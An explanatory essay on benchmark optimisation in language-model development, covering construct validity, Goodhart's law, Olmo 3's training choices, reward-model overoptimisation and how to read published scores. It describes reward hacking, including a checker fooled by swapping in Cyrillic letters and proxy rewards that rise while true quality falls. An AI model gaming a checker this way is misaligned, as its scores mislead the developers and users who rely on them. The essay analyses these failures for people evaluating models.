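# Benchmark-driven optimisation in AI development, and whether benchmark gains track general intelligence

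## What benchmarks measure and what general intelligence could mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks for language models, the text-trained systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, cover areas including school arithmetic, graduate science, programming and office work. Developers quote the scores when they release a model. While building it, they also choose data, training methods and settings to raise the scores. This is called benchmark optimisation, or informally "benchmaxxing" when developers take it to excess. Because of it, a rising score may mean that the model has become more capable in general, or that its developer has become better at producing that score.

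In the 1960s, buyers ran benchmark programs on several computers to decide which to buy, as Raji, Bender and colleagues recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In the 1980s, IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA brought a similar idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors received the same task and public training data, and a referee scored their entries. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

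### From one question to a leaderboard

GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one from the training set, in which a girl sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The solver must find how many she sold altogether, which is 72. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included only if the two answers matched.

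A model may answer such a question with several lines of working, but *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, scores only the final answer. A program compares the last number in the reply with the stored answer, so a model that reaches 72 by faulty reasoning gets full credit. The benchmark score is the share of test questions with a correct final answer.

Written answers are hard to score automatically because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising those wordings are language models, which are what is being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls this the field's "Key Problem". Benchmark designers therefore often use multiple-choice questions or answers that a program can match exactly. Otherwise they pay people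 to grade the answers or have another model do it.

A harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits within which a model takes a test. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), for example, one prompt for GSM8K instructs the model to reason inside one marked section and answer inside another, and a second prompt adds three worked problems before the question. Such choices can change scores a great deal. Biderman and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B the same science questions in two common prompt styles, and it scored 56.7% with one and 81.3% with the other. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, did better with the style that gave Mixtral its lower score.

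A benchmark suite is several benchmarks reported together, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined a leaderboard that listed 548 model configurations in July 2026, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. A single operator runs every model on it in the same harness. Organisations consult such rankings when choosing what to buy.

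The models on these lists go through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection, as an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment more likely next time. The model gains most of its knowledge of facts and language in this stage. Post-training includes everything done afterwards to turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent, such as training on examples of good answers.

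Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of post-training in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. Arithmetic problems with stored answers work as well for RL as for testing, and the *Prompt Dominance* experiments use GSM8K for RL.

### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

Whether better benchmark scores mean greater general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" means. People who argue about it tend to mean one of three things: efficiency at learning new skills, a statistical factor behind many test scores, or competence across the work that people do.

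Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the best-known account of intelligence as learning efficiency. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently the system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are the knowledge built into the system at the start, experience is the practice or data it receives, and generalisation difficulty reflects how far the test situations depart from that practice. If two systems begin with similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks unknown in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

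Chollet's definition addresses a problem with measuring skill alone. Developers can raise a system's skill by adding built-in knowledge or data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores a very large number of game situations, each with a suitable move, and responds to a new situation with the move for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the table can play any video game well, but its ability to generalise stays fixed and tiny. Chess skill is evidence of intelligence in people, because they must use general abilities to learn the game. However, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with methods that extended to little beyond similar board games.

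Chollet's formal definition separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. During a training phase, the system encounters situations from a task, receives feedback and generates programs to handle them. The evaluation phase tests only the last program, which can no longer change, and its skill is its average score over new situations. In this account, intelligence is a property of the process that made the program. For a neural network trained to play one game, that process is the training algorithm, and the finished network is its output. The distinction is less clear for a language model, which can still learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt after its training has ended. Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, to measure this kind of learning.

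Chollet does not offer this as the one true definition, and others have objected to treating it as one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. People learn quickly on problems that resemble the ones they evolved with and badly on many others, so Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense and ties any measure of it to a chosen range of tasks.

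Psychologists use the term differently. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests is around 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor, a statistical dimension that the tests share, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives these figures and reports the same pattern in 591 language models on 12 tests. General intelligence in this sense is a pattern of correlation with no threshold, so a group of weak models can show it as clearly as a group of strong ones.

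In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single underlying capacity that would explain it, and one can accept that the pattern exists while denying that the capacity does. Language models call for particular care because they learn from overlapping collections of text. Newer models also tend to beat older ones at everything, which would produce correlations even between unrelated abilities. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence or achievement, the machine equivalent of having studied a great deal. Gignac and Szodorai, in *Defining Intelligence*, expect current ways of training and testing AI to lead to achievement.

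Companies more often take general intelligence to mean competence at work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in this spirit, built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. Its tasks are much closer to what employers care about than puzzles are, but producing a good document on request is still some way short of holding down a job autonomously. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that OpenAI's definition does not describe generality, because work that someone will pay for is only a subset of all tasks.

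Some proposals combine these meanings. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes its list of abilities from a century of factor analysis, the statistics behind the general factor, but sets the breadth and depth of human cognitive skill as the level to reach. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to compare several families of definition. The test case was the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition by task performance supported the claim and a definition by skill acquisition did not, while an economic definition could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did the scoring, but the disagreement does not depend on fine judgements. More test results would not resolve it, because the definitions measure different quantities.

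A hypothetical example shows how a model can improve by one definition of general intelligence but not by others. Suppose a developer further trains a model called Larch on two million worked examples of office tasks from 40 occupations. Its success rate on new tasks from those occupations rises from 45% to 65%. Employers can now give it more of their work, so its competence across work has grown. Its scores on ten other benchmarks, in mathematics, science and reading, have not changed. The gain is therefore specific to one family of tests, and a general factor does not include such gains. Larch also needs as many examples as before to learn a new kind of puzzle, so it has not improved by Chollet's definition.

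Now suppose the developer retrains Larch from scratch on ten times as much text of every kind, and it gains ten points on every benchmark. Its score on the general factor rises, but its learning efficiency may not, because it needed ten times as much experience to reach the higher scores.

### Construct validity

Nobody can directly observe general intelligence in any of these senses, and a benchmark is useful only to the extent that its score is evidence about it. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

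Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "general" ability fail on this point, and they explain why with a children's story in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots, another for tall things), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper applies the comparison to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks that researchers treated as a measure of general language understanding. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely by practical matters such as licensing and file formats, with no theory of language understanding to determine what went in. ImageNet's coverage was also uneven, with 45% of its pictures in one analysis coming from the United States and about 1% each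 from China and India. Even so, Microsoft in 2021 described beating the human score on GLUE's successor as a milestone toward general AI.

Raji and colleagues argue that expanding a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability, because any dataset is finite and reflects its creators' choices. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time.

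This argument is convincing about GLUE, but it is less clear that every finite test must fail in the same way. Pollsters and examiners can justifiably draw conclusions from finite samples if they can say what the sample represents. But nobody has listed the tasks that "general ability" covers, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them. Competence across 44 occupations is easier to sample than intelligence in the abstract, but a claim about it is also narrower.

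A test's validity for people does not carry over to machines either. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, give the example of the bar exam, which predicts competence in human lawyers because the understanding needed to pass it is also useful in the job. A model that passes has shown that it can produce correct answers to legal questions, but its ability to advise a nervous client still has to be tested. Riemer and Peter also claim that when developers optimise for a test, models get better only at that test, but they offer no measurements of other tasks to support this empirical claim.

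In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They broke each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A benchmark can go wrong in any of these three parts. Among the papers that defined their phenomenon, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

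On a test of 200 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points from the choice of questions alone, so a rival model's 73% may be higher only by chance. Poor sampling causes a different problem, because the questions may not represent the skill being tested. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict success with large numbers.

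They judge GSM8K to be generally valid for school mathematics, with two reservations. Its questions have probably leaked into training data, which would inflate later scores, and treating success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning" needs more argument than it usually gets. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review and describes academic practice better than the tests on current leaderboards. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was moderate.

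### Goodhart's law

A benchmark may be valid when published but lose that validity once developers optimise for it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

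El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and in particular on how common very large gaps are. If they are common enough, optimisation will mostly find high scores that come from these gaps.

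*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break. In the simplest, called regressional, the measured score is the ability that matters plus noise, so picking the highest score also favours lucky noise. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a model and noise accounts for half the variance in their scores. Assuming normally distributed errors, a winner that scores ten points above average is only about five points better in ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat because the developer can discount the winning score accordingly. This corrects the estimate of the winner's ability, but the developer still can't tell which version is best.

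Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes scores into a range where the old relationship between score and ability no longer holds. Between 30% and 70% on an arithmetic benchmark, a higher score may well mean better arithmetic, but near 100% the remaining differences may come mostly from errors in the answer key. Extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because the earlier data may show no sign of the change.

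Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a score in a way that doesn't advance the goal it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. An AI developer would do the same by drilling a model on the multiple-choice format, which raises its score on a science benchmark without teaching it any science.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when there is a second party with its own aims. For example, a hospital that wants good medical advice may buy whichever model tops a medical leaderboard. A vendor who knows this can win the contract by tuning a model to the leaderboard's questions.

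## How benchmark scores steer training

A benchmark can shape a model that never trains on any of its questions. Developers cannot afford to train a large model several times to learn which data or settings work best, so they try the options on smaller models or shorter runs and keep whatever raises the benchmark scores. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code, and intermediate and finished versions of its Olmo 3 models. The largest model has 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and took about 56 days and $2.75 million of computing to train. Commercial laboratories publish much less, so Olmo 3 shows how the practice works but gives only limited evidence of how far each company takes it.

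### Small trial runs choose the data

Pretraining text comes from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and other sources, and the developer has to decide how much of each to use. The Olmo team trained trial models of up to one billion parameters on different mixtures and compared the models' scores on its own benchmark suite, OlmoBaseEval. It worked out the full recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the large model.

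Small models may do no better than guessing on hard mathematics, so better training data can leave their scores unchanged. The team therefore also measured how much probability a trial model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte. Suppose the correct answer is "72", which is two bytes long, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 64. That is six bits, or three bits per byte. If a new data mixture raises the probability to 1 in 16, the figure falls to two bits per byte. The model will probably still answer wrongly, but the developer can see that the mixture helped.

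Chance differences between runs also make benchmark scores harder to use for training decisions. Ettinger and colleagues used 23,000 scores from 70 existing models to group benchmarks that ranked the models similarly into clusters such as mathematics and code. They judged changes to the training data by the cluster average and discarded tests too noisy to guide a decision.

All this is ordinary engineering, since anyone who wants a model that is good at code must measure code somehow, and averaging over many tests gives the developer less reason to cater to the quirks of one. But only gains that the suite measures count as improvements. The Olmo team gave priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code, so these trials could not detect whether a text made the model better at advising a grieving friend. A developer acts improperly by searching for documents that contain a test's questions,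 or by choosing data to suit one named test and then presenting the score as independent evidence of ability.

### Benchmark-like data arrives late in pretraining

Many developers now end pretraining with a shorter stage, called midtraining, on selected material. For Olmo 3 this stage covered 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), less than 2% of the 5.9 trillion in the main stage. The team mixed its best ordinary text with a large amount of task data: mathematics and coding problems, general-knowledge questions with answers, and examples of following instructions.

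The seven-billion-parameter model's average on the mathematics cluster, which includes GSM8K, rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Some of that gain is probably new mathematical skill, since the model had just been trained on a great many problems, but some may be familiarity with the usual format of such questions and solutions, which would help much less outside the test. The two scores don't show how much each contributed.

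Developers can legitimately train models on practice problems, provided they remove any test questions and disclose this stage of training. The Olmo team published its midtraining data and the tool it used to look for test questions. However, Koyejo observes in *Compass and certificate* that when developers train toward a test task to different degrees, the ranking is distorted even though none of them has cheated. A model trained on many word problems may outrank a better model trained on few.

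### Scores pick the version that survives

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in training and under different settings, and use benchmark scores to help decide which to keep. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the team ran midtraining twice in parallel, merged models from the runs and evaluated the results before choosing a final version. In the first stage of post-training, the team tried four learning rates, which control how large each adjustment to the model is, and then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

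A developer can reasonably choose the model version that scores best on a benchmark, but reporting that same score overstates the model's ability, even if the developer used no leaked answers. The chosen version's score is partly due to luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The more versions the developer compared, the larger the overstatement.

The remedy is to test a model on benchmarks that played no part in decisions about its training. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four such benchmarks and did not run Olmo 3 on them before release. The finished seven-billion-parameter base model improved on its predecessor, OLMo 2, both on the mathematics cluster the team had tracked during development (54.7 against 41.7) and on the held-out mathematics test (23.7 against 16.2). Compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, however, it led by almost 18 points on the cluster and trailed by 0.4 on the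 held-out test. The two may cover different mathematics, so this does not prove excessive tuning, but anyone who saw only the cluster scores would have expected Olmo 3 to win clearly on the held-out test.

### Why a gradable test is easy to train on

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a training run involves far too many attempts for people to grade. Like benchmarks, it therefore favours tasks that a program can check. A developer who has the program that grades a benchmark needs only new questions to train a model on the same kind of task.

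A programming contest benchmark, for example, consists of problems and hidden tests that run each submitted program. To train for this benchmark, a developer gathers old contest problems, writes variations on them and attaches similar tests. Researchers call each problem, together with its tests and tools, an environment. The developer can then run RL in these environments or, with less compute, have a model write many solutions and use the ones that pass as worked examples for training.

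Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that his main complaint about benchmarks is that they are verifiable environments almost by construction. They are therefore immediately open to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. He wrote that teams at the laboratories inevitably build training environments similar to the benchmarks. He summarised this as "Training on the test set is a new art form", although the practice he described is training on tasks similar to those in the test set.

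It is legitimate to train a model on contest problems to make it better at them, and to report the result as a contest score. It is not legitimate to train on the test's own questions or light rewordings of them. Between these cases, developers can copy a benchmark's format, tools and typical tasks to varying degrees while keeping every question technically new. The resulting score is valid for that kind of task, but misleading when the developer presents it as a sample of the model's general ability. The public can seldom tell how closely a model's training resembled a benchmark, since few companies describe their training environments.

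A program that checks answers can also reward something other than doing the task. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) gives an example from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with mechanical constraints. One prompt asks for a story that uses the capital letter "I" no more than once. The checker counts that letter but doesn't check whether the response is a story. A response that replaced each "I" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter got full marks. If a model trained against this checker happened to make that substitution, training would reinforce it.

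RL has nonetheless coincided with faster progress on tests overall. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before, with the change around April 2024. That was roughly when the leading laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of RL. Progress on a separate measure, the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. This timing is consistent with RL making models more capable in general, but also with RL working best on tasks that a program can grade, which make up much of these measures.

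### The release chart sets the next target

When a company launches a model, it publishes a chart comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its rivals, and the rivals use the chart to plan what to work on next. *Olmo 3* compares its main model with nine others on 16 benchmarks and describes the result as narrowing the gap to Qwen 3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A team that wants to close the rest of such a gap can see from the comparison which scores it needs to raise.

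Heiner says that after a launch, users often try the model, find that it falls short of its benchmark scores and accuse the laboratory of benchmaxxing. Laboratories keep doing it because higher scores help with marketing and internal politics. The scores remain influential because a very large public wants help choosing a model, and anybody can recognise a famous leaderboard, while judging a benchmark's method takes expertise and time. Heiner works for Surge, which sells evaluations built with paid experts and so stands to gain when people distrust cheaper ones.

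Better benchmarks are expensive to build. Heiner estimates that a hypothetical coding benchmark of 1,000 tasks, each taking a software engineer 60 hours to write, would cost $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of the tasks as models improve. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Raising a score is expensive, but developers know how to do it, whereas they have no comparable method for designing a test whose score is worth raising.

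Developers can legitimately aim at a rival's published score and advertise a success, but publishing only the favourable runs is improper. A fair chart gives the conditions of each test and includes the results where the model lost, as the Olmo 3 table does.

### Stronger on tests than in use

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known account of the results of these steps in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic effect lagged far behind. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

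He offered two explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, was that RL makes models too single-minded. The second concerned how people choose what to train on. He argued that developers pretrain on all the data they can get but must choose their RL environments, because the possible variety is enormous. He had heard that every company had teams producing these environments. Those teams want the evaluations to look good at release, so they take inspiration from them, perhaps without quite intending to. Patel remarked that this makes the human researchers the real reward hackers. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, training them this way would produce high scores and weak everyday performance.

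Sutskever compared two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every existing contest problem and then generate more. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, and suggested that pretraining might be a kind of 10,000-hour course. Sutskever answered that the second student has "it", a quality he had seen in a fellow undergraduate but did not explain.

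Sutskever's argument depends on the claims that developers model their RL tasks on benchmarks and that the resulting skill does not spread very far. It is a well-placed insider's hypothesis, which he said could explain a lot, and he acknowledged that the first claim came partly from hearsay. He also contrasts pretraining and RL too sharply, since the Olmo team was already using benchmark scores to choose its pretraining mixture in 2025. If benchmark scores narrow a model, the narrowing can begin during pretraining.

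Karpathy reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argued that capability rises sharply near domains where a program can check the answer, so a model is at once "a genius polymath" and a confused schoolchild. He said that he had lost trust in benchmarks during 2025, although he credited the same training method with producing strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. He also pointed out that human intelligence is uneven in its own way, so unevenness alone does not show that a model lacks general ability.

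The Olmo 3 results offer a small illustration of both halves of this view. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter assistant scored 0.9 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, and the Olmo 3.1 reasoning model of the same size scored 78.1. On PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things of varying fame, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, it rose from 36.4 to 57.5. The largest gain was on AIME, where answers are easiest to check, but GPQA also improved. The two models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show what caused each change.

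### The mathematics of pushing on a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a reward model's score can be optimised before it stops being useful. Reward models are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to score answers that no program can check.

Measuring human preferences at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a substitute. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. When they then optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

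One of their two methods was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite. To say how much optimisation this involves, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting model would normally write. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed

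R(d) = d(a − bd).

The reward of the starting model is zero by definition. The number a gives the initial benefit of each unit of d, and b sets how quickly the benefit wears off. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Take an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.1:

| Answers per prompt (n) | d | True reward, d(1 − 0.1d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
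| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
| about 10⁴⁴ | 10 | 0 |

The first 16 answers give nearly half of the greatest possible gain. The reward peaks at d = 5, and by d = 10 the selected answers are no better than the starting model's, however high their proxy scores. The last two rows lie far beyond any experiment. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to runs with n up to 1,000 and confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. In their data, b shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model could withstand more optimisation.

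For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b log d), with separate values of a and b. RL moves the model much further from its starting point for the same benefit, so the same d represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When the researchers compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked more alike, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak. They attributed b mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation leads to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

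The results carry over best to benchmarks that depend on preferences. A model tuned for a leaderboard based on users' votes is rewarded for whatever wins votes, and can drift in the way the formula describes. Heiner shows a response to the question "What time is it?" that gives several options with bold type, bullet points and emoji, and says a careful human judge would reject it. He also describes a general pattern similar to the experiment's, in which benchmark scores and human ratings improve together, then only the benchmark scores improve, then the ratings fall. He gives no measurements of this pattern.

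The comparison is weaker for a test with an exact answer key. The key for GSM8K stays accurate even when a model writes something unusual. Most of the gap between score and ability has other sources, chiefly the small sample of questions and the narrow choice of format. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting, in which a model does well on a finite set of examples and worse on new ones, can count as a special case of Goodhart's law. But their experiment doesn't imply that more training for an arithmetic test must eventually make a model worse at arithmetic. The training may simply stop helping. Developers also watch many tests at once, whereas the experiment optimised a single score, and its language models were of the GPT-3 generation, too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The formula gives a reason to expect diminishing returns and possibly harm, but it can't be used to predict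 where either begins on a benchmark.

Under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh judgements k times during RL raises the final true reward by bd log k. This reduces the loss from the b term but leaves the initial slope a unchanged. By analogy, a steady supply of new questions should limit drift towards behaviour the test was not designed to judge, but it would not fix a test that measured the wrong ability from the start.

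### What benchmark competition has achieved

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all of these complaints. In an essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he lists the charges of gaming, narrow research goals and scores that do not carry over to the real world, and adds, "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine-learning researchers put test sets that statisticians would have kept secret on the internet, competed on them for years, and still made progress. In his 2026 book of the same title, Hardt asks why that worked.

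Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which introduces an interview with Hardt, describes how a benchmark redirected a whole field. In 1987, DARPA's first benchmark for turning speech into text showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat statistical methods that AI researchers considered dumb. Shared data and a common score made it hard to keep defending a favoured approach by argument alone. The 1987 result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long period of low interest and scarce funding. That result was also correct, and the statistical approach is the ancestor of today's language models.

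In the second episode, by contrast, a benchmark led researchers to a method that proved useful far outside image labelling. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Few researchers expected much of such networks at the time, but the result was difficult to explain away because everyone had the same pictures and the same scoring rule. Research turned to deep learning within a few years.

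Hardt's essay explains part of this success by distinguishing rankings from scores. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of models tends to stay the same. Models that did better on ImageNet did better on many other datasets. The ranking also held when researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset they had built from noisy web pictures. Koyejo cites a 2019 test in which researchers collected new pictures using ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed.

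Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can be good for guiding development but bad for certifying a system. A developer choosing between two training recipes needs to know only which is better, and a mistake wastes some training. A hospital or a regulator needs to know whether the system is good enough, and other people bear the consequences if it is not. On this view, most of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe use benchmarks to guide development, but the release chart encourages the public to use them to judge whether a system is good enough.

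Hardt himself identifies a weakness in the defence. His best evidence comes from image classifiers, whose developers all trained on the same pictures. Language-model developers each assemble their own data, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it had more training on similar material, so even the ranking of models becomes unreliable. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the test task before comparing them. This requires permission to train each model further, and companies that keep their models' parameters private can refuse it or allow it only on their own terms.

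## Checking how a published score was obtained

Outsiders can seldom give two companies' models equal training before comparing them, but they can check how each published score was obtained. The details are usually in footnotes or a separate note on method. These should state who ran the test, which model version and harness they used, how many attempts the model was given, what the developer left out, and how large the random error is.

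### The conditions of the test

Developers run many of the tests in their release charts themselves and often take rivals' figures from elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, says in its method note for *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that it uses other providers' self-reported scores unless it marks an exception. A developer knows how to get the best results from its own model and has little reason to put the same effort into a rival's. A result from an outside operator who runs every model the same way is therefore better evidence. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard for software tasks, lists the harness and the model separately and marks the results that its team has reproduced.

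A published score can depend on which versions of the model and the benchmark were used. Anthropic sells one set of parameters as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on version 2.1 of the same benchmark and 37.3% on version 4.0.

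The harness matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps, because it also determines what happens when the model's memory fills up. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. The main leaderboard for SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, mixes simple agents with elaborate systems that make several attempts and review them. To compare the models themselves, the organisers also run each one in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent.

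Testing models in the same harness makes the comparison fair, but that harness may not match what customers use. According to Meta's announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own coding program so that they would perform best together. A score from a common harness might therefore understate the performance that users of Meta's program get, while a score obtained with that program would overstate how well the model performs in other software.

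Allowing more attempts raises a score if one success is enough. Researchers write pass@1 for the success rate on a single attempt and pass@5 for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on a software reverse-engineering test in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Averaging over attempts, by contrast, reduces noise without giving credit for the best try. Meta's method note for the first Muse Spark reports an average over 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified, but pass@5 on a visual test, following that test's leaderboard.

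Developers also decide what to leave out or change. OpenAI omitted the Claude Fable models from three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions. Whether that is fair depends on what the reader wants to compare, since the models may have the knowledge but are little use to a biologist if they won't answer. Meta repaired faulty tests for three SWE-bench problems before scoring, which is reasonable but makes its score slightly less comparable with scores on the original set.

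### How large the random error is

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 500 questions and its successor scores 70%. A score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2.2 points for the old model and 2.0 for the new one. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.70 × 0.30/500) ≈ 0.030, or 3 points.

The rise is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. On a benchmark of 113 tasks, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and the same rise could easily be due to chance.

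The two models normally answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question gives a more precise result. Suppose the new model gets 80 questions right that the old one missed, and misses 30 that the old one got right. The net gain is still 50 questions, but its standard error falls to about 2 points because the 390 questions on which the models agree no longer add noise. Release charts rarely include the question-by-question results needed for this calculation.

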